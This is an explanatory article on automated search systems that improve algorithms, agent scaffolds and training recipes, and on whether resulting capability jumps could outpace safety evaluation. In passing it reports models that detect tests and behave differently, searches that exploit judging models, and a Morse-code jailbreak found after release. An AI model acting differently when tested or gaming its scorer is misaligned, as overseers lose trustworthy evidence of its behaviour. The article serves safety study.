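# How fast a capability jump from automated search could outpace safety evaluation

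## What are automated search and safety evaluation?

Automated search uses a program to improve something, such as an algorithm, an AI agent or the recipe for training an AI system. The program generates candidate versions, scores each one and builds the next batch from the best. More computing power allows more attempts. Safety evaluation is the testing and review meant to show what dangerous things an AI system can do, whether it would do them, and whether safeguards hold. AI companies now use AI models for part of the research that produces the next models, so capabilities could grow faster than anyone can check them.

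### A search loop in miniature

An automated search for a faster sorting routine might start by making fifty copies of a working one, each with a small random edit, such as swapping two lines, changing a constant from 8 to 16, or deleting a comparison. It runs every copy on a thousand shuffled lists and discards any that return a list out of order. Most fail this test, because random edits usually break code. The search then times the remaining copies and uses the fastest as the starting point for the next fifty. Nobody has to understand why that copy is faster. If, for illustration, one round in five finds a 3% saving, a hundred rounds bring twenty savings, which together cut the running time by about 46%.

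The scorer is the part that checks and times the copies, and the search optimises only what the scorer measures. If all the test lists are short, the winner may do very badly on long ones. If the lists never change, a routine that has stored the answers will beat every routine that works them out.

Real scorers are not much more elaborate. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a search over retrieval algorithms, the code that picks out documents to match a query. Each program's score is 0.8 times the average share of relevant documents found in the top hundred results, plus 0.2 times a measure of how well the top ten are ordered. The system also records how long each program takes, but speed does not enter the score, so a slow program outranks a fast one with slightly worse results. The system breeds new programs from some parents in an elite archive and others chosen at random from the wider population,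 because a search that only refines its best program tends to get stuck.

### When a language model writes the edits

A language model can replace the random editor without changing the loop's basic structure. In the version that *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes, the system samples a parent program from an archive, prompts the model to write a mutated child, and scores the child. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024, was an early and influential example, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a better-known successor.

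A model trained on a vast amount of human code makes better edits than a random editor. A random editor will almost never turn a simple insertion sort into a merge sort, because that takes many coordinated changes, and most of them break the program if made alone. The model can write the whole replacement at once, which means far fewer wasted attempts.

Familiarity with human code may also limit the search. If a model's edits favour the standard structures in its training data, the search could keep returning to the same few designs. This is hard to detect in an ordinary run, because selection by the scorer also makes programs converge. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) therefore examines the mutation step on its own, following chains of repeated edits to map how often they revisit the same programs. Each extra attempt is less useful when the model favours familiar structures more strongly.

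The loop matters more for safety when it is used to improve AI. One target is the scaffold, meaning the code, tools and prompts around a model that let it act as an agent. Engineers can improve a scaffold without retraining the model. *SeaEvo* (2026), a search system that tracks strategies in plain language as well as the programs themselves, includes scaffold design among its benchmarks. *EvoX* (2026) evolves the search strategy itself, meaning the code that picks the parent, the type of edit and the past programs to show the model. It judges each strategy by how quickly it improves the best solution. The language model at the centre doesn't have to change in either case. The loop closes fully only when search finds a better way to train models, somebody trains one, and the new model starts proposing the edits.

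Parts of that larger loop are already running, although people remain in it and there is no simple way to score much of the work. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after seeing a large amount of the company's private data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

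### Evolutionary, gradient-based and open-ended methods

The sorting example is evolutionary search, which varies the candidates, scores them, selects among them and repeats. It needs only a score for each candidate, so it suits program code, where you can't move two per cent of the way from one line to another.

Gradient-based methods need that smoothness. A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. Calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would reduce the loss. Training repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. One step adjusts billions of weights at once, each in a useful direction, whereas an evolutionary search would have to find improvements by trial and error. Developers train today's large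 models this way. The two methods can also be combined, with an evolutionary loop proposing a change to the training recipe and gradient descent training a model with it to produce the score.

According to *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), open-ended search can use either mechanism but has a different aim. Ordinary optimisation drives a loss towards a minimum and then stops, whereas open-ended search keeps producing new problems and solutions without one fixed goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended to a given observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Novelty means that the output keeps bringing new information, and learnability means that the observer can make sense of it. Television static is not open-ended, because every frame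 is new but there is nothing in it to learn. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the same definition but acknowledges that it is subjective, because what is novel to one observer may be old to another.

An open-ended version of the sorting program might set itself the problem of searching a sorted list, then of compressing one, and archive odd programs in case they help later. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) calls such finds stepping stones, meaning discoveries whose value shows only when something else builds on them. In *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report, Ken Stanley, then head of OpenAI's open-endedness team, called open-endedness a key advantage of natural evolution and found it largely absent from machine learning. It also makes evaluation harder, because a fixed goal such as faster sorting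 helps an evaluator decide what to test, while a search that sets its own problems offers much less guidance.

### What a safety evaluation asks

Safety testers first check whether a system has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into hardened computer networks, helping with biological weapons, or doing AI research unaided. A poor result may only mean that the system was prompted badly, so testers try to draw out its best performance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first published process for tracking catastrophic risks, commits it to testing versions of a model that have no safeguards and are specially trained for the misuse in question.

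Propensity is what the system tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of experts, argues for measuring both capability and propensity, because a capability shows that harm is possible but only propensity shows how likely it is. Propensity is harder to observe. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

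The remaining part of safety evaluation is testing safeguards, which include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and securing its weights. OpenAI's 2023 method was to run the same tests before and after adding safeguards and compare the risk levels. Testers also attack the safeguards directly to see whether they break, but they do not always find the flaws in time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that one system consistently gave bomb-making instructions when the request was in Morse code, which was discovered only after release.

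Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines the answers in an argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument relies on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that mitigations would probably stop catastrophic harm from less severe misalignment. If one claim is weak, the argument depends more on the others.

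A safety evaluation is much harder to automate than a scorer, which only picks the better of two candidates on a fixed test. The evaluation has to support the claim that the system will not do something terrible in conditions nobody has tried, and the 2025 consensus was that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Developers hand some of the evaluation work to AI, but Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that human operators may then struggle to verify the oversight itself.

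### Good's argument and OpenAI's warning

The idea that machines might improve machines at a runaway pace is much older than today's systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine would design better machines than people can. There would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", he wrote, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In the fuller text that Gizmodo reprints, that sentence ends with a condition that people often leave out: the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

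Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last, from a speed explosion, in which each generation is only faster. If machines that do AI research double their own speed after two years of work, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings fits into four years. Physical limits would stop the process at a finite speed, but possibly one far above human level.

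The argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because it gives a reason to think that each machine could build a better one, but no reason to think that the improvements stay large. As a toy example, suppose the first machine is 10% better than its designers and each later gain is half the one before (5%, 2.5% and so on). Capability then levels off about 21% above the start. If every generation gains 10%, there is no ceiling. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) made this the central issue, framing it as the return on reinvesting cognitive gains in further cognition, and named the case where progress levels off the "intelligence fizzle". Models of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond it, are largely attempts to estimate that return.

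An intelligence explosion, as the term is currently used, is AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Automating research would not necessarily cause one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

In a footnote to its 2023 framework, OpenAI wrote that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". The footnote is attached to the framework's highest risk level for autonomy, which a model would reach if, among other things, it could do AI research with no human help. OpenAI did not estimate how large or fast such a burst would be but, unlike Good, compared it with the time people need to respond.

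### Pace and discontinuity

The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes "fast takeoff" from "discontinuous takeoff", terms that people often use interchangeably. Speed is how quickly capabilities rise, and continuity is whether they follow a trend that somebody could have projected. Progress at any speed can be smooth or come in sudden jumps. Here, a discontinuity is a jump that does in one step what the earlier trend would have taken many years to do.

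An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In an invented example, one company's systems start with a time horizon of four hours that doubles every month, reaching 256 hours after six months. Another company's systems also start at four hours, on a trend of doubling once a year, but a new training method takes them to 256 hours overnight. The first company could have predicted its increase from its trend, whereas the second company's increase would have taken six years at the old rate.

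The first company's evaluators know roughly what is coming and can write suitable tests ahead of time, but they can't test systems fast enough. By the time they finish evaluating one, the company has already replaced it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites a mild version of this problem as one reason for revising OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI was releasing better models more often than ever and needed evaluations that could keep up.

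The second company's evaluators may have plenty of time between systems and still be unprepared, because their tests and safeguards were built for four-hour tasks. Protections such as hardened security take time to put in place, so the 2023 framework relies on forecasting risks early, but a forecast from the old trend would have been useless here. A quiet year after the jump doesn't help much either if internal deployment, the company's own use of a system, began the next day. Anthropic says one limitation of its own risk assessment is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

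### Three durations to compare

Whether safety evaluation keeps up depends on how long it takes compared with generation time, which is the time for one cycle of an AI system helping to build its successor. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a similar measure. One sign of "critical" self-improvement is a generational advance, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks), sustained for several months. OpenAI wrote that at that rate its current oversight practices would be insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

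Doubling time is how long a measured quantity, such as the time horizon, takes to double. It can differ from generation time, since a new generation may bring half a doubling or three doublings. Testers can calculate it only while they can still measure the quantity, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

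Evaluation lag is the time between a capability first existing and the end of a safety evaluation that covers it. For example, on 5 November 2026 the nonprofit METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July, or about four generations at the four-week pace in OpenAI's example. The lag looks much shorter if a company's own assessment counts, since Anthropic published its own in August, and longer than 113 days if the models had the capability before 15 July.

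## What have automated search systems achieved?

Automated search has cut the time it takes to train Google's Gemini models by 1%. It has also improved a simple coding agent from solving a fifth of a set of programming tasks to solving half. Nearly all the clear successes come from problems where a program can check and score each attempt.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve needs two things from its user, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*: a program that already runs, however badly, and a scorer. The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The scorer is usually a Python function that runs the program and returns one or more numbers, with higher always better. AlphaEvolve then goes round this loop, with many copies of each step running at once:

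1. A database stores the programs tried so far, with their scores and outputs. Its design borrows from older methods that keep the best program of each of several kinds and let separate populations evolve apart, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.
2. The system draws a parent from the database, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, some instructions and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or a research paper. A language model can write part of the instructions, which then evolve in a database of their own.
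4. A Gemini model replies with a code change, written as passages to find and the text to replace them with. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
5. The scorer runs the new program, starting with small, easy tests so that a broken program fails cheaply. Scoring one program can take around 100 hours of computing, which the system spreads over many machines.
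6. The new program goes into the database with its scores and may become a parent.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines using millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples, partly because it uses much stronger models.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record, set in 1969, was 49. The search started from a standard optimisation program and needed 15 successive changes. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, often by a small margin. For example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, when the previous record was 592 spheres.

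Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. Results on matrix multiplication got significantly worse when they used only a small model, left background out of the prompt, stopped evolving the instructions, or let the search edit only one part of the program. Results on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem also got worse when every attempt started from the original program. The same computing budget achieved less when spent on these unconnected attempts, which shows that gains build on one another within a run.

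### What AlphaEvolve changed at Google

AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle, and a good rule avoids this waste. A simulator scored candidate rules by replaying past workloads. AlphaEvolve found a formula a few lines long that also did better on recent workloads the search had not used. Google deployed the formula in all its data centres, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

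AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for splitting large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training into pieces that suit the chip, and scored candidates by their actual running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The new rule made this part of the training code 23% faster on average, but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. These figures imply that the code originally took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, each in a different place or by a new method.

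The saving in engineers' time was much larger. Novikov and colleagues write that the optimisation took days instead of several months, or instead of weeks according to the announcement. If many small improvements each arrive that much sooner, together they could speed up research even though no single one matters much.

AlphaEvolve's effect on chip design was slight at first. It removed some unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, but Google's ordinary design tools independently caught the same improvement at a later stage. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs was so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went straight into the silicon. The May 2026 update also credits the system with finding better rules for deciding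 what to keep in fast memory. It found them in two days, while earlier work had taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's code changes, and AlphaEvolve helps to train Gemini, so the two form a larger feedback loop. Novikov and colleagues also found that the search improves as the underlying model does. But the 2026 update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and the earlier 1% saving is far too small to show whether the loop speeds up with each generation of models.

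### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

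The search began with one agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round the system picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code to produce a child. The scorer then gave the child 10 real programming tasks to check that it could still edit code. Children that passed got 50 more, and the strongest got up to 200 in total. Any child that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

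After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes were simple, such as letting the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, while others altered its workflow, such as having it make several attempts and use a model to choose the best. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a basic agent, and the final one was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, so much of the gain came from catching up to existing designs.

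The gains transferred to other models. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested other models in the finished scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19% with the original scaffold to 59.5% with the evolved one, a larger gain than the search had produced for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23% to 33%. A scaffold evolved on a current model may therefore make a later model much more capable as soon as that model is released, and a safety evaluation that used only a basic scaffold would miss this.

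Some evidence also suggests that improvements compound. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress tapered off quickly, whereas agents that had already improved kept finding further improvements. Progress also suffered without the archive, because one bad change could spoil everything after it. Performance dipped twice along the best agent's lineage before improving again. But the language model and the procedure for choosing parents never changed, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

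One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a successor that shares experience between agents, and puts the cost of a full run of either system at about $13,000, mostly for the scorer. Four changes in the history of its best agent account for 52 of the 60 percentage points gained, while three rounds of work on the editing tools added only 8.

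The cost of scoring limits how precisely these systems can measure progress. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for instance, uses only 60 tasks from each of two harder benchmarks to keep costs down. With 60 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is about six percentage points, so an apparent small improvement can easily be due to luck.

Other successors change how the search chooses and makes modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them, with gains in more than one domain. That removes one fixed part of the original design, but the underlying model still limits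 the system unless somebody trains a better one.

### Learning rules and chip code

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error, and an update rule determines how the system changes after each reward. People have usually designed these rules by hand. Researchers at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) used gradient-based search to find one automatically. They represented the rule as a neural network, gave it to a large population of agents playing different games, and adjusted it in the direction that would improve the agents' performance.

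The resulting rule, DiscoRL, beat or matched the best existing rules on several difficult benchmarks. A version discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in unfamiliar environments, and adding more varied environments to the search made the rule stronger. The search scored rules by the agents' performance, which is easy to measure in a game. DiscoRL can train new agents, but the experiment didn't use it to search for its own successor, so it doesn't test whether improvements compound across generations.

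*RLDiscover* (2026) describes a search over learning rules written as ordinary code, starting from three standard algorithms. The evolved programs improved on all three, and some completed tasks at which the original had failed. Scoring a learning rule requires training something with it, so the system reserves most of its computing for promising candidates. Independent searches found some of the same ideas, which also worked on other tasks. Searches of this kind can still be narrow. The one in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) changes the learning rule but keeps the network design, optimiser and training loop fixed.

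NVIDIA's agentic variation operator, or AVO, gives the language model more control over the search than AlphaEvolve does. In AlphaEvolve, a fixed program chooses the parents and decides when to run the scorer. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, gave both jobs to a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, which could also read manuals, run diagnostics and fix its own mistakes before submitting code. They had it improve code for attention, the central calculation in most language models. The scorer gave zero to any code that produced wrong numbers and otherwise measured its speed on NVIDIA's B200 chip.

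The agent worked for seven days without human help, explored over 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. The final code was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source version. Experts had spent months on both. On some shorter inputs there was no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues measured speed on the same settings that the search had optimised. However, the agent adapted the code to a related form of attention in only 30 minutes, and the adapted code was again faster than both.

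Each version built on the last, but progress came in jumps separated by long plateaus. The largest single change made one form of attention 8.1% faster. Although the code improved over the week, the agent working on it became no more capable.

### Agents that train models overnight

Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this alone. Each agent got a small raw model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. It had to find its own data and choose its own training method. The full test covers four small models and seven benchmarks.

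In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model to write short programs. It collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but the job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, which raised the model's score from 0% to 28.7%. In its remaining time, it trained on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model fees.

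The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. Showing the raw models a few worked examples, without further training, gave 18.1%. But progress was quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%.

Newer agents have closed much more of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four small models, with a score of 36.5% for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.8% for the developer's own version. The agent closed about 79% of the gap between the raw model's score and the developer's, compared with 36% for the best agent in March. The comparison is rough because the March figure averages over all four models.

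The developers' versions have to do well on a wide range of tasks, whereas each agent trains a model for one benchmark at a time. The test also doesn't measure compounding, because every run starts from a raw model and the resulting model never becomes the next agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a step toward compounding. Its method generates large numbers of post-training tasks and records how agents tackle them, so that developers can train models to do post-training.

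### A pipeline that writes research papers

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that attempts the whole research process. It proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing papers, runs experiments, writes up the results and reviews the finished paper. It uses models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

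The system searches mostly at the experiment stage. It builds a tree in which each branch varies an earlier experiment and may run for up to an hour. It starts with a working prototype, then tunes it, runs the main experiments and tests which components matter. No simple measurement, such as running time, can determine which experiment is most worth pursuing, so a language model chooses based on the measurements, the training behaviour and the quality of the plots. A complete paper takes from several hours to more than 15.

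With the organisers' permission, Lu and colleagues submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and one of the three papers scored 6.33, above the average score needed for acceptance. The other two scored too low, and the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. People had selected the most promising outputs along the way but did not edit the papers.

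Lu and colleagues report that the papers get better with newer models, but this judgement comes from their own automated reviewer. On conference papers from 2025, the reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it wrongly accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, who were judging a different set of papers. A system that searched for papers this reviewer accepted would therefore find many weak ones. Of the seven such systems that *The more you automate, the less you see* lists, only the first version of The AI Scientist covers peer review. Its papers don't improve the system that wrote them, so gains don't compound from one paper to the next.

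### Does a good scorer explain the gains?

These cases suggest that search makes large gains where a fast and reliable scorer exists. PostTrainBench allows a rough test of this, because the same agent had ten hours on each task but the scorers differed. The table gives Rank and colleagues' March results for Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over the four small models. The last column is calculated from the others.

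| Task | Scorer | Raw model | After agent's training | Developer's version | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | Exact match | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | Exact match | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School maths | Exact match | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Health advice | Language model | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Short programs | Running the code | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
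| Competition maths | Exact match | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Creative writing | Language model | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

Function calling and creative writing fit the pattern well, but competition maths does not. The agent made little progress there despite a perfectly clear scorer, probably because ten hours of training can't teach a small model to solve problems far beyond its ability. The science result is also less impressive than it looks. The raw models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, partly because they didn't answer in the required format.

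The size of the gain depends on the room left for improvement as well as on the quality of the scorer. With the same kind of scorer, NVIDIA's agent gained at most 7% over the company's heavily tuned library on two common forms of attention, but made a newer alternative up to 4.1 times as fast as the existing expert-written version.

The November results weaken the pattern further. *TrainExplorer* reports that, on Qwen3-4B, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37.2% on creative writing, against 49.2% for the developer's version, and 32.6% on health advice, against 29.6%. Language models score both tasks, so newer agents can evidently make large gains with a less objective scorer. How much better people would find the writing and advice is less certain, because an agent can also learn what the judging model rates highly.

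Much less is known about automated search on tasks that have no trusted scorer, such as choosing a research direction or judging an idea's importance. One approach is to improve the judge during the search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that evolves paper-writing agents together with their reviewers, and proof-writing agents together with their graders. This could make the judging stricter as the work improves, but if writers and reviewers come to make the same mistakes, scores will rise without any improvement in quality. Checking for this requires an outside standard, which for research usually means having people read the papers, so the check can go only as fast as they read.

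Some safety work has a usable scorer. Google DeepMind lists safety mitigations for frontier models among the areas where AlphaEvolve has helped, but gives no figures. Search can plausibly improve a safeguard when the scorer measures, for example, the share of known attacks the safeguard blocks, but a safety evaluation also has to cover unknown attacks.

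## How far does more compute take search?

If a search's attempts are independent, each further gain takes far more compute than the one before. If each attempt builds on the best so far, the same amount of compute can achieve much more, until improvements run out or the scorer can no longer detect them. Repeating the search that produced human intelligence would take more compute than any computer could provide, but today's searches have a far better starting point than evolution did.

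### Independent attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance. As a rule of thumb, a search needs about 1/p attempts, so raising p tenfold cuts the number needed to a tenth.

Often the aim is to find the best candidate possible. If quality follows a bell curve, the average height of the best of n candidates, in standard deviations above the mean, grows very slowly:

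| Attempts | Chance of a success if p = 0.001 | Chance of a success if p = 0.000001 | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1% | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 4.9 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute improves the best candidate found by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the second by about 1.0. Using a language model whose average candidate is one standard deviation better has about the same effect as the second increase.

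The bell curve is only an assumption. Returns diminish much more slowly if a few candidates are enormously better than the rest. For example, if the share of candidates more than x times as good as a typical one falls as 1/x², every hundredfold increase in attempts makes the best candidate about ten times as good. It is unclear which distribution fits ideas for training AI systems.

### Building on each winner

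A lock with six ten-digit dials has a million combinations, so guessing at random takes about a million tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, sixty tries are enough. Cumulative search works when the scorer rewards partial progress, as the click does.

The same applies to edits to a program. Suppose the effects of random edits follow a bell curve and the average edit makes the program two standard deviations worse. The best of 10,000 edits to the original program improves it by about 1.9 standard deviations. If the search instead splits the 10,000 edits into 100 rounds of 100, starting each round from the best program so far, the total improvement is about 50 standard deviations.

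This assumes that edits stay as useful as they were at the start, but they usually become less useful because the search finds the easy improvements first. If the average edit becomes three standard deviations worse instead of two, the gain per round falls from about 0.5 to 0.04. The search can continue, but each unit of compute then yields about a fourteenth as much improvement.

The money and compute needed for scoring limit how many rounds a search can run. The search itself can need few language model calls. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports about 134 in a typical run of 100 rounds. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) estimates that testing a scaffold usually costs between $1 and $10, and one published search spent about $300 to test some 50 scaffolds. Scoring a new recipe for training a large model costs far more,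 because the full test is a training run. If one run takes 10^24 operations, a budget of 10^27 allows a thousand attempts. Developers can test recipes on small models instead, but a recipe that beats the others there may not do so on a large model.

When scores contain random error, a search also selects partly for luck. If the error is as large as the real differences between candidates, half of the winner's apparent lead is luck, on average. If the error is three times as large, luck accounts for nine-tenths. Luck's share therefore grows as a search matures and its candidates become more alike.

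Gideoni and colleagues found this in searches for scaffolds that answer competition maths questions. The scaffolds the searches picked scored over ten percentage points lower on new questions. A simple hand-made scaffold, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, dropped by only about five points. The new questions were probably harder, but repeating the original tests ten times showed that the picked scaffolds had never been as good as their scores suggested. Reducing the scoring error to half a percentage point would make scoring more than 20 times as expensive. Retesting only the most promising fifth is cheaper, and it found a scaffold about as good as the hand-made one with ten votes.

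Checking the final result also costs money. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own scaffolds, the searches took 4,233 agent runs and testing the results on fresh problems took another 2,820. Separate searches can also produce very different results, and *TurboEvolve* (2026) gives this variation as one reason that verifying an apparent improvement is expensive.

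### What recent experiments measured

Several experiments compared cumulative search with repeated sampling on similar budgets. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes searches for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method was allowed 64 programs from the same language model. Repeated sampling gained little after the first few programs, while every evolutionary version kept improving. In *EvoMAS* (2026), a search over ways to organise teams of AI agents solved 42.7% of a set of real programming problems using 29 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), while picking the best of many separate attempts solved 37.8% using 40 million.

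But much of the complexity of evolutionary systems may be unnecessary. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. One method asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, and asked for more. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could account for some of the difference, but both simple methods also beat it on eight of ten problems in a separate test of optimisation programs.

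These results fit the finding that AlphaEvolve does worse when every attempt starts from the original program. The better of the two simple methods also gives the model earlier work, so access to that work may matter more than an elaborate rule for choosing parents. The small budget also limits what these results can show. On the 11-dimensional sphere problem, both simple methods reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and its users supplied more mathematical knowledge.

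How people formulate the problem can matter more than the search method or the budget. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tried lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three of their methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. That improvement is about 20 times as large, and no amount of search within the old formulation would have found it. People did the reformulating in these experiments, but a system that could reformulate its own problems well might improve in sudden steps.

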